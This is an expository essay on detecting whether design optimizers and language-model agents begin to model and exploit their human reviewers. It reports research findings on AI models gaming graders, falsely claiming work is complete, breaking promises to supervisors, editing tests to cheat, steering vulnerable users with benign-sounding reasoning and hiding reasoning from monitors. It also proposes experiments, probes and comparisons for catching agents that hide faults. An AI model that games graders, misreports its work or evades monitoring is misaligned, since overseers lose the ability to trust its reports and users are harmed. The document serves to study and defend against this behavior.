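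In another trial, the model received the same numbers but was not told that they described a stent. It moved a link away from a crown that the simulation's artificial supports had strained, which avoided a flaw in the simulation but did nothing for the stent. This was a single reply, but it suggests that withholding information can make a model worse at telling real improvements from measurement artifacts.

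### Reasoning about grading during training

OpenAI looked directly for reasoning about graders in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), part of its work with Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. Metagaming here means reasoning about feedback or oversight that the task as stated doesn't mention, so thinking about scoring doesn't count if the task fully explains how it will be scored. Much of what GPT-6 Astra might have thought about its judge would therefore not be metagaming.

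The researchers compared versions of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, from a stage of training that rewarded only capabilities and came before any safety training. A monitor read the reasoning each version wrote before answering and flagged metagaming. Metagaming became more common during this stage, both in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and in OpenAI's internal collections of hard engineering tasks. It increased similarly in more recent training runs.

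In the engineering tasks, the model increasingly reasoned about grading or oversight, but the rate at which it suspected a test of its alignment stayed at zero. That rate rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in the alignment tests.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also didn't get significantly better at telling tests from real use when researchers asked it to. OpenAI suggests that the model had become more inclined to metagame, rather than more able to.

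This inclination depended on what the model could gain. In one test, the researchers told it that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its release, and reasoning about the evaluation became much more common during training. When they told it instead that a low score would prevent release, there was no such increase.

After the capabilities stage, o3 received further training before its release, including safety training. The effect on metagaming varied widely:

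| Test | Metagaming late in capabilities training | Metagaming in the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Pressure to falsify a log of measurements | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| High score leads to an unwanted consequence | 23.5% | 54.5% |

The impossible coding task is the closest to engineering. It tests whether the model will falsely claim that the work it submits is complete. In one example, the model reasoned about which hidden tests might catch its workaround for the requirements. In the log test, falsification also fell, from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. This looks like a success, though OpenAI does not yet know whether the model stopped reasoning about graders or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

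Metagaming is much rarer in everyday use. OpenAI manually confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent, Codex, and about 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT replies. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout the stage of o3's training that the researchers examined, so most metagaming during that stage evidently did not lead to cheating.

In later discussion, one of the researchers said that requests to fix the bugs in a body of code produced a lot of metagaming, including speculation about what hidden tests would check. Very simple Python problems and vague one-off questions about AI research produced almost none. The researcher suggested imagining a model that has only seen tasks with a reward for the right outcome, and asking when thinking about feedback would have helped it. These remarks are informal, but they suggest that technical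 content alone doesn't prevent such reasoning.

### Teaching a model opposite beliefs

Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why a model acts. A model may consider its grader and then ignore it, or follow the grader's preferences without mentioning them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about their grader and measured whether their behavior changed too, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). As an example of the problem, they cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

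Højmark and colleagues started with harmless choices of coding style, such as whether Python code builds a list with an explicit loop or with a compact one-line form called a comprehension. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides from a world where the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed an AI model acting on it. The measure was:

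grader gap = (comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (comprehensions when users want them and the grader doesn't)

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, a gap of 30 points in the grader's favor. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both parties and negative for one that followed its users.

The opposing party is necessary because a model may assume that different parties agree. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favored comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law and began to use comprehensions. So a change in behavior after a model learns about a single party doesn't show whom it is trying to satisfy.

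Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 from its capabilities training. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another in pairs, which required 36 retrained copies of each version, and ran the copies on 14 coding tests. On average across the tests, the gap between the grader and each of the other three parties widened in the grader's favor during training. The gaps between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little, which makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become more responsive to whatever the documents said.

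They also used the method to test honesty. In one test, an agent needs a certain tool to finish a coding task, but can get access to it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. With an early version of o3, the first copy broke its promise 40 percent of the time and the second 24 percent. With a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent.

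The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents. The large change therefore came from the documents teaching it that the grader rewards honesty. These nearly stopped it from breaking its promise, even though they also stated that the leadership wanted the task finished. A test of honesty would have rated this copy highly, although its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader.

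Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. These are the gaps in the grader's favor, in percentage points:

| Model | Behavior measured | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, early and late in capabilities training | Breaking a promise | 16 | 78 |
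| gpt-oss-120b, before and after learning to cheat | Using comprehensions | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5, before and after learning to cheat | Using comprehensions | 2 | 15 |

The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, and the cheating models also became more responsive to a grader's taste in code, so they had learned something broader than one trick. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that the model had absorbed the training less strongly.

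The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The versions tested had no safety training, so a released model might behave differently. Models also often failed to recall the invented facts in complex settings, so a small gap in those settings doesn't prove that a model is indifferent to its grader.

### Graders and human reviewers

Højmark and colleagues define the grader as the automated process that scores a model's work in training. The users and leadership in their experiment are people, and the invented documents even included the claim that users more often accept code in the style they prefer. The late versions of o3 still became more inclined to follow the grader over these people. This is strong evidence that training can make a model follow whatever scores it, but it doesn't show that the model became more inclined to predict human reviewers.

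The difference matters because exploiting a program and exploiting a person require different knowledge. Suppose a program tests a power grid controller on 50 simulated faults. To exploit the program, an agent only needs to know or guess which faults are on the list, then design for those and neglect the rest. It can't persuade the program to skip a test. A human engineer might think of a fault that isn't on the list, so an agent that wanted to hide a weakness would have to predict what the engineer would ask and which explanation would satisfy them. Volkswagen's defeat device exploited a test procedure, so it didn't need information about what inspectors believed.

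Developers often use a language model to grade answers that a simple program can't check, and such a grader may judge them much as a person would. In OpenAI's log test, o3 speculated that the scoring might use a language model to judge whether its answer was believable. A false report that passes such a grader would probably convince many people too. Training against such graders could therefore teach a model about human reviewers even if no person reads its work.

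A habit learned from grading programs may carry over to human reviewers, but this is still conjecture. Højmark and colleagues' method could help settle the question if researchers added a human review panel to the parties in the documents. If later versions of a model also increasingly favored the panel over users, there would be much more support for the view that capable optimizers will model their reviewers whatever the task.

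### Understanding the brief or pleasing the grader

Some critics think metagaming is mostly ordinary comprehension, and that the name makes it sound suspicious. A model has to work out what a text's author wants, and if the author plans to run tests, thinking about those tests is part of understanding the request. Whether the tests are part of the task depends on what the author had in mind, which the model can't see.

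Suppose a client asks for a pump controller that copes with sensor faults. An agent trying to predict the hidden tests might consider sensors that stick at one value or stop sending a signal, and design for both faults, as a careful engineer would. This reasoning is harmless as long as the tests measure what the client wants.

This objection is a good reason not to treat every mention of a grader as a warning sign, and OpenAI agrees that metagaming is not harmful in itself. But it doesn't explain what happens when the grader rewards something other than what the client wants. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, a user asks for an odd number, while stray data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. A late version of o3 gives an even number. The experiments with opposite beliefs create the same conflict systematically. If the models had only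 been inferring what their client wanted, they would have followed the users or the developer, but the late versions often followed the grader.

The critics also point out that released models rarely behave like this in everyday work. A model that looks for loopholes in a scored exercise may discuss software design sensibly with the same programmer for hours. The critics suggest that models have learned to recognize tasks that resemble their training, with a clear goal, a definite end and a score, and to behave differently in them. No controlled experiment has tested this explanation, but it fits the very low rates of metagaming in Codex and ChatGPT.

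Design optimization has a numerical objective, a fixed budget and often a scoring script, so it looks more like training than a conversation about what patients need from a stent does. If the critics are right, replacing the people in a task with a score could make a model more likely to fall back on habits it learned from graders.

### Ambiguity, difficulty and training

Højmark and colleagues suspected that ambiguous situations make models think more about grading, and they included ten of their 14 tests for that reason. Some of the informal remarks about o3 support this. In one group of about 100 tests, users gave explicit permission for steps that would otherwise look risky. The model reasoned extensively about grading in only one, a request for a convincing phishing email for a training course, where it was unclear whether a well-behaved model should comply. But ambiguity doesn't explain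 why the grader gap grew clearly in a set of plain requests for short Python functions, and less strongly and consistently in coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

Difficulty explains more of the written reasoning. A model that can easily solve a problem will pass almost any fair test, so it gains little by guessing what the test contains. On a hard problem, knowing what the grader checks may decide whether the model gets any reward. This fits the contrast between the hard engineering tasks and the very simple Python problems. Yet the short Python functions were also easy, and the late versions of o3 still followed the grader's preferences on them. Perhaps a model rarely reasons about its grader on easy tasks but will follow the grader's preferences once it has learned them. The documents may also have drawn its attention to graders.

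Training history is the best-supported explanation, because the researchers compared models at different stages of training on the same tasks. Neither ambiguity nor difficulty explains why a later version of o3 reasoned more about grading than an earlier one on the same test, or why gpt-oss-120b became much more responsive to its grader after learning to cheat. But training doesn't explain everything, since the same model reasoned about its evaluation much more when it could gain from a low score. Most plausibly, training creates the tendency to reason about grading, and a hard task with unclear criteria gives the model a reason to act on it.

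This suggests that how engineers write a brief matters, as well as whether the task involves people. GPT-6 Astra was given its objective and its scores after every round, so it would have gained little by guessing at hidden criteria. An agent designing a power grid controller to pass hidden tests could gain much more by guessing what they contain, although its task is just as technical. A classical solver would have no habits from earlier grading in either task.

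## How the shift could be detected

To find out whether an optimizer has begun to model people, engineers need to know whether it has information about people, whether it uses that information, and whether it scores better by influencing them. They need more than one method to answer all three questions.

| Method | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Change only what the optimizer learns about its reviewers or buyers | Whether it uses information about them |
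| Change whether approval has any effect on the outcome | Whether the benefit of approval explains its behavior |
| Compare approval with independently measured quality | Whether approval still tracks quality |
| Read a neural network's internal activity with a probe | Whether it has the information |
| Read an agent's written reasoning | Sometimes, why it acted |

Several of these methods are new. The *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that researchers still don't know much about how well many monitoring techniques work or where they fail.

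### Changing only the reviewers

An observer often can't tell why an optimizer chose a design just by watching it, because a pump that pleases its reviewers may simply be a good pump. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for a different problem, in which an AI system watches a person's choices and tries to infer whether the person perceives results accurately. For one kind of bias, an unbiased person in a different environment would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so no amount of watching can distinguish the two. Intervening helps an observer detect confirmation bias. If the observer makes one option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives it up, while a person with confirmation bias keeps choosing it. The proof doesn't cover design optimizers, and intervention doesn't reveal every bias, but the result is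 a good reason to experiment on an optimizer instead of only reading its records.

The experiment keeps the physical problem fixed and changes only what the engineers tell the optimizer about the people who will judge its work. Suppose a language-model agent designs a heat pump and writes a report for a review panel. The brief requires the pump to heat the house fully at −10 °C, but the cost limit is tight, and the easiest way to meet it is to build a pump that falls short in very cold weather. Every run uses the same simulator, heating load, component prices and cost limit. The engineers write three briefs:

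- **Careful panel:** the panel will rerun the cold-weather simulation. It meets on Tuesday.
- **Control:** the panel will rerun the cold-weather simulation. It meets on Thursday.
- **Hurried panel:** the panel will read only the two-page summary. It meets on Tuesday.

A language model can produce different designs from the same brief, so the engineers run the agent 100 times with each. Afterwards they simulate every pump at −10 °C with software the agent can't reach. Someone who doesn't know which brief led to which report then checks whether the summary admits any shortfall. These results are invented:

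| Brief | Pumps that fall short at −10 °C | Shortfalls admitted | Shortfalls hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful panel | 10 of 100 | 9 | 1 |
| Control | 12 of 100 | 11 | 1 |
| Hurried panel | 30 of 100 | 12 | 18 |

The control brief shows how much the results vary when nothing relevant changes. Moving the meeting to Thursday changes the number of weak pumps by 2, while the hurried panel raises it by 20. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 such experiments. The agent therefore uses what it knows about the panel in both the design and the documentation. Engineers need to measure both, because an agent that designed the same pumps for either panel but disclosed their faults only to the careful one would pass a test of the hardware alone.

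The two panels want the same things but differ in how closely they check. If one panel hated noise, a quieter pump would be the right response. But how closely a panel checks doesn't affect how much heat a house needs in January, so it is no reason to build a weaker pump.

These results still don't show that the agent hides faults to win approval, since it may just skip work that nobody will check. A fourth brief can help separate these explanations. It describes the hurried panel but adds that the pump will go into production whatever the panel concludes. If the number of hidden shortfalls drops from 18 to about 1, the agent was probably hiding them to win approval. If it stays near 18, the agent probably skips work wherever it expects no check, or has a habit from earlier training. Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition of exploited influence rests on a similar comparison, between a system that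 can gain by changing people and one that can't.

Engineers can test an agent's treatment of buyers in the same way. In the earlier example, an agent that maximizes adoption should switch from heat pump A to B, which costs less to run, if the engineers tell it that buyers count ten years of running costs instead of three. In making that switch, the agent is predicting buyers' choices, not influencing them. But its sales leaflet should give A's running cost as £800 a year however the engineers describe buyers. If the figure falls when they describe buyers as people who never check their bills, the agent is misleading buyers.

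Williams and colleagues illustrated how their trained therapist model treated vulnerable users by comparing its responses to two users who differed only in their character traits. The model gave the two users different advice.

### Making the test trustworthy

The agent may not believe what it reads about the panel. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues point out that models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt. They think prompts can sometimes expose a model that follows its grader but can't measure the tendency reliably, so they used further training to give models opposite beliefs. A company that rents its model may have no way to do that, but it can at least put the information where an agent would normally find it, such as the minutes of an earlier review meeting. A clear difference between briefs is then good evidence. Finding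 no difference is weaker evidence, because the agent may have overlooked the minutes or recognized the test.

Any mention of a panel may also lead the agent to think about reviewers when it otherwise wouldn't, so the engineers should include a brief that doesn't mention reviewers. If hidden shortfalls are as common with this brief as with the hurried panel, the agent may assume by default that nobody will look closely, and behave better only when told the panel is careful.

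The engineers also need to know that the test can catch an agent that hides faults from hurried panels. Højmark and colleagues checked their method by training three copies of a model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each copy was trained to please. A heat pump maker could likewise train one agent to hide faults and confirm that the test exposes it. A pass by an ordinary agent would then be easier to interpret, although an agent trained to hide faults crudely may be easier to catch than one that learned to do so by itself.

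### When approval and quality diverge

Another sign is a widening gap between how much people approve of an optimizer's work and how good the work is by an independent measure. Suppose a manufacturer trains its design agent on buyers' ratings and releases four versions of a heat pump. It also meters a sample of homes through the winter. The figures are invented:

| Version | Buyers satisfied after one week | Heat delivered per unit of electricity |
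|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 83% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 90% | 3.0 |

Buyer satisfaction and pump efficiency both rise from version 1 to version 2. From version 2 to version 4, satisfaction rises another 14 points while efficiency falls back to its version 1 level, so something other than efficiency is now raising satisfaction. Comparing the two measures requires no access to the optimizer and no theory of how it might mislead anyone. The comparison can therefore reveal a trick that nobody anticipated.

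The gap can have causes other than persuasion. The later pumps may be quieter, a real improvement that the efficiency meter doesn't measure, so the manufacturer should also measure noise and reliability before it suspects persuasion. The buyers may also have changed, for instance because a public campaign made heat pumps popular. And the optimizer's curse produces a gap even when the optimizer doesn't model people, because a search favors designs that raters happened to overestimate. A fair comparison between two versions therefore needs the same number of candidates and the same raters.

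An independent measure also has to cover the specific harm. Williams and colleagues trained their models until user ratings stopped rising, and harmful behavior became more extreme along the way. The safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, but they still improved the models' scores on standard safety tests. Someone comparing user ratings with those scores would have seen both improve and found no gap.

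Engineers can't wait for a power grid controller to fail in use, but they can collect the agent's designs in which independent testing found a fault and send them to two panels of reviewers who don't know about the faults. One panel gets each design with the agent's report, and the other gets the design files alone. If the first panel approves 40 percent of the faulty designs and the second approves 15 percent, the reports make faults harder to notice. This doesn't show that the agent knew about the faults, because an honest report by an agent that overlooked them could have the same effect.

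Trends in the optimizer's own behavior can give an earlier warning, as when Cursor noticed its coding model asking more questions and making fewer edits. But someone has to choose in advance which behavior to count.

### Behavior that targets a few people

Averages can hide an optimizer that misleads only a small group. Suppose a heat pump maker's sales agent targets 2 percent of customers, the smallest share of vulnerable users that Williams and colleagues reported, and a manager reads randomly chosen conversations to find out. The chance that *n* conversations include no targeted customer is 0.98^*n*, so the manager needs:

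1 − 0.98^*n* ≥ 0.95

The smallest number that satisfies this is 149. After 100 conversations, there is still a 13 percent chance of having met no targeted customer.

The manager may not recognize a pattern from one misleading conversation, because a single exaggerated claim about running costs looks like an ordinary mistake. The manager has to read 313 conversations for a 95 percent chance of encountering at least three targeted customers. If the manager recognizes only half of the misleading conversations, they have to read 299 for a 95 percent chance of spotting even one.

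A language model can read every conversation, but it will misclassify some. Out of 10,000 conversations, 200 would involve targeted customers. A checker that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would flag 180 misleading conversations and 490 honest ones. Only 27 percent of its warnings would be correct. The checkers that Williams and colleagues used recognized open encouragement of harmful habits well but often missed subtler steering.

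Paired comparisons need far fewer conversations than random sampling if the engineers can guess which trait matters. They could send the same question twice, once from a customer who mentions comparing energy bills and once from a customer who mentions trusting whatever the installer recommends. Every pair then tests the suspected behavior, whereas only one random conversation in 50 does. However, this method could miss the shift if the agent picks up on a cue that no engineer thought to vary.

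### How probes work

A probe tests for a concept inside the network, even before the concept affects the output. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record the activations for examples that differ in the concept, then fit a simple classifier to them.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used this method to look for signs that a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They took 16 pairs of short prompts, in which one announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and computed:

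direction = average of (activations for the real user − activations for the evaluator)

To score a new prompt, they multiplied its activations by the matching numbers in the direction and added the results. A high score means the prompt looks like ordinary use, and a low one means it looks like a test.

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as an AUROC. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example with the concept than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In all six open models that Heidari and colleagues examined, the probe at the best layer separated real users' messages from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7. They also examined earlier training stages of two models and found the distinction was already present before any assistant training.

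In at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test questions, another model found no sign that the answering model suspected a test. The probe's score hardly predicted which answers did show suspicion, and in most of the models it did no better than a random direction.

Probes for facts about users can look even more accurate. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, a 2025 study of how stereotypes affect chatbots, probes for users' demographic attributes reached 100 percent accuracy by the middle layers of every model.

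### What a probe's score is worth

A probe's high score may reflect only what the text already gives away. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) reexamined published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chatbot's activations. The probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time, but a simple classifier that counted words and phrases in the conversation, with no access to the chatbot, was right 92 to 98 percent of the time. The users were invented characters whose lines revealed the attribute. Garg concludes that the scores neither show nor rule out that the chatbot had its own model of the user.

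Garg's remedy is to measure a probe against what simpler information can predict:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe's score can be compared with a floor, the score of a classifier that sees only the text's surface, and a ceiling, the best possible score. For example, researchers trained probes to recognize true statements about the sizes of numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish and English translations. The probes scored 0.97, while a text classifier trained the same way scored 0.49, no better than guessing. The probes therefore achieved (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94 percent, of the possible improvement over the text classifier. Engineers who train a reviewer probe on heat pump briefs that describe hurried panels should likewise test it on bridge or software projects that suggest a hurried reviewer in entirely different words.

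The wording of the training prompts matters just as much. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing ordinary use to make 36 versions of the probe, keeping the task text identical. Across four sizes of one model, larger models scored higher with one description of ordinary use (a correlation of +0.94 between size and score) and lower with another (−0.82). Two published studies disagree about the direction of this trend, but both results fall within the range Noël found. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variation in scores.

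Noël estimates that a comparison of models based on one wording has a reliability of 0.018, where 1 is perfectly reliable. Unlimited test questions would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. So if a company's new design agent scores higher than its old one on a single-wording probe for "thinking about reviewers", the company has learned almost nothing about which agent thinks about reviewers more. Noël criticizes the measuring method but leaves open whether models represent being tested.

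Activations also often add little to what engineers can learn from a model's output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, predicted errors from the question, the answer, the model's stated probabilities and its consistency over repeated tries. Adding activations raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on an open-ended task and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The gain on the open-ended task was small partly because the other information was already nearly sufficient. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which predicts where models are prone to shortcuts in physics problems, reports a rise from 0.705 to 0.772 that could be due to chance.

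Some results are more encouraging. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), when a request's wording was misleading, probes correctly identified the abilities it called for 79 percent of the time, against about 62 percent for classifiers that saw only the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes beat a text classifier only modestly before a model had reasoned about a decision, but substantially afterwards. Engineers should therefore read an agent's activations after it has worked on the design as well as after it has read the brief.

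*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by about 3 percentage points at most. A model need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the outside world. But refusing is the model's own decision, so its activations must encode it somewhere. A probe may therefore be better at detecting a decision to leave a fault out of a report than at detecting whether the report is accurate. Training such a probe would require known cases of concealment, which are hard to collect without staging them.

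### From having information to using it

Even a perfect probe for whether a language-model agent represents its reviewers would provide little evidence that the agent had begun to optimize for them. Nearly every such agent has already learned about clients and inspectors from its training text, and if a brief mentions a review panel, the model's activations will represent the panel as they would any other topic in the brief. An alarm triggered by these representations would therefore go off on almost every project.

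To show that a model uses information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and observe what happens. Heidari and colleagues pushed four models' activations toward the "evaluator" side while the models answered. The models then wrote as though they suspected a test more often, scoring 0.2 to 1.5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore affect what a model writes, but it may not have affected the original answers, since a strong enough push in many directions will change a model's behavior. At some strengths, one model returned empty answers.

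Another approach works backward from the model's output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looks for the individual neurons behind a model's guess about its user, such as the user's gender based on a stated love of lifting weights. The setup forces the model to state its guess, and the paper describes its examples as relatively contrived. A design agent that writes 40 files over several hours would be much harder to trace.

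A company with access to its agent's activations could also run the panel experiment by changing those activations directly. Engineers would write many differently worded pairs of briefs, with one brief in each pair describing a careful panel and the other a hurried one, and use them to find the direction in the activations that separates the two. They would then give the agent a brief that doesn't mention a panel, push its activations toward "hurried", and count the shortfalls it hides. As a control, they would push equally hard in random directions. If only the "hurried" push increases concealment, the agent's information about reviewers can affect what it discloses. This method avoids the problem that an agent may not believe its brief, but the push may create a state that never occurs in ordinary work. The result is most convincing when changing only the brief produces the same effect.

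### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it is the only method that can reveal an explicitly stated purpose. Two agents might both put the cold-weather results in an appendix. If one wrote that the summary was over its page limit and the other wrote that the panel never reads appendices, the engineers would know to worry about the second report. OpenAI's evidence that o3 increasingly speculated about its graders came from the model's written reasoning.

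An agent's written reasoning may still be misleading. Williams and colleagues asked their trained therapist model to reason in writing before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes by misreading what the user had said, and it rarely stated a plainly harmful motive. A monitor that searched for bad intentions would have missed most of these cases. Checking the reasoning against the facts would work better, for example by checking whether the user had said that the habit was helping.

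Written reasoning has been useful for monitoring partly because models were bad at disguising it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had trouble controlling how their reasoning looked even when told to. Later that year, however, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better initial training on text can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that later training can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable.

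UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Training a design agent on acceptance signals, such as sales and approvals, may make its written reasoning less informative. According to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a mismatch between the reward and what developers want can itself have this effect. Sales and approvals match quality only roughly, so an agent trained on them might hide its reasons more than one trained on a good physical measurement.

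Training may also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. This helped with three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the model isn't learning directly what a monitor would miss. It is unclear whether developers of commercial agents will pay for another training stage.

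For now, an agent's statement that it is hiding a fault from a panel is strong evidence that it is doing so and deserves immediate investigation. Reasoning that never mentions the panel is much weaker evidence that the agent is hiding nothing, and this evidence will weaken further if these trends continue.

### Classical optimizers and language-model agents

Classical optimizers are far easier to examine. A gradient-based solver produces no written reasoning, but an engineer can read its objective and list everything that enters it. If the list contains no demand formula, survey or acceptance signal, the solver has no information about how people will respond. If it contains a demand formula, the engineer can change one weight and rerun the search. Suppose the formula adds 0.5 to a heat pump's attractiveness for a "money saved" display. If the display disappears from the design when that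 weight is set to zero, the solver was using the weight. Most such solvers return the same answer every time from the same starting point, so one rerun may be enough. A causal influence diagram can also show whether a design can affect the score by changing people.

Searches that learn from real responses, such as an app tuned by trial and error, fall between a solver and a language model because they may not contain a readable model of people. Kasirzadeh and Evans' comparison suits them, although it usually requires simulated users. If a company also selects among many copies of a program, the small tests and context swapping that Krueger and colleagues used can help show whether the selection rewards slow influence. Measuring the gap between approval and quality is also useful for these systems, since it doesn't depend on how the search works.

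Reading a language-model agent's objective reveals little about whether it is modeling people, because the agent already has knowledge of them. Changing the brief is the best starting point because it requires no access to the model's activations, and a company can do it with design problems it already has. Shuffling an agent's simulation results, as Starostina and colleagues did with the stent, shows whether the agent uses the physics, but not whether it also uses its knowledge of the panel. Probes and tests that alter activations are mainly for companies that build the models or for users of open models.

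The amount of testing should depend on what could go wrong. A few hundred extra runs take little computing for an agent that sizes heat pumps with a fast simulator. For the stent, where each run needs 15 two-hour simulations, 300 runs would take 9,000 hours of computing. That much may still be reasonable for a grid controller that millions of people will depend on.

### False alarms from good design

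Good engineers change their designs for the people who will use them, so a test that treated every such change as suspicious would be useless. Suppose engineers tell an agent that many buyers have poor eyesight, and it doubles the size of the figures on a heat pump's display. Then they tell it that buyers rarely check running costs, and it doubles the size of the "money saved" figure, which is based on a comparison with an outdated electric heater. The two changes are physically almost the same, but the first helps people read a true number, while the second makes a misleading one more prominent.

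A report for a town council should explain terms that a report for engineers can leave out, and it should probably be shorter. The agent may therefore have an honest reason to move the details of a stress calculation to an appendix when its readers change, but not to change the result or drop a fault that would affect the council's decision. Before the experiment, the engineers can list the facts that every version of the report must contain, and count only changes to those facts as warnings.

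Some cases will remain unclear. An agent might describe a pump as "quiet" to one panel and give its noise level in decibels to another, and both statements could be true. The engineers can then show both reports to the panels, along with what the agent knew about each panel when it wrote them. People who get larger figures because of poor eyesight will usually be glad of the change. A panel that learns it got the vaguer report because its members read quickly will probably ask for the other one. The check is limited because reviewers can judge only the differences they are shown, and an agent that has already lowered their standards may have changed what they object to.
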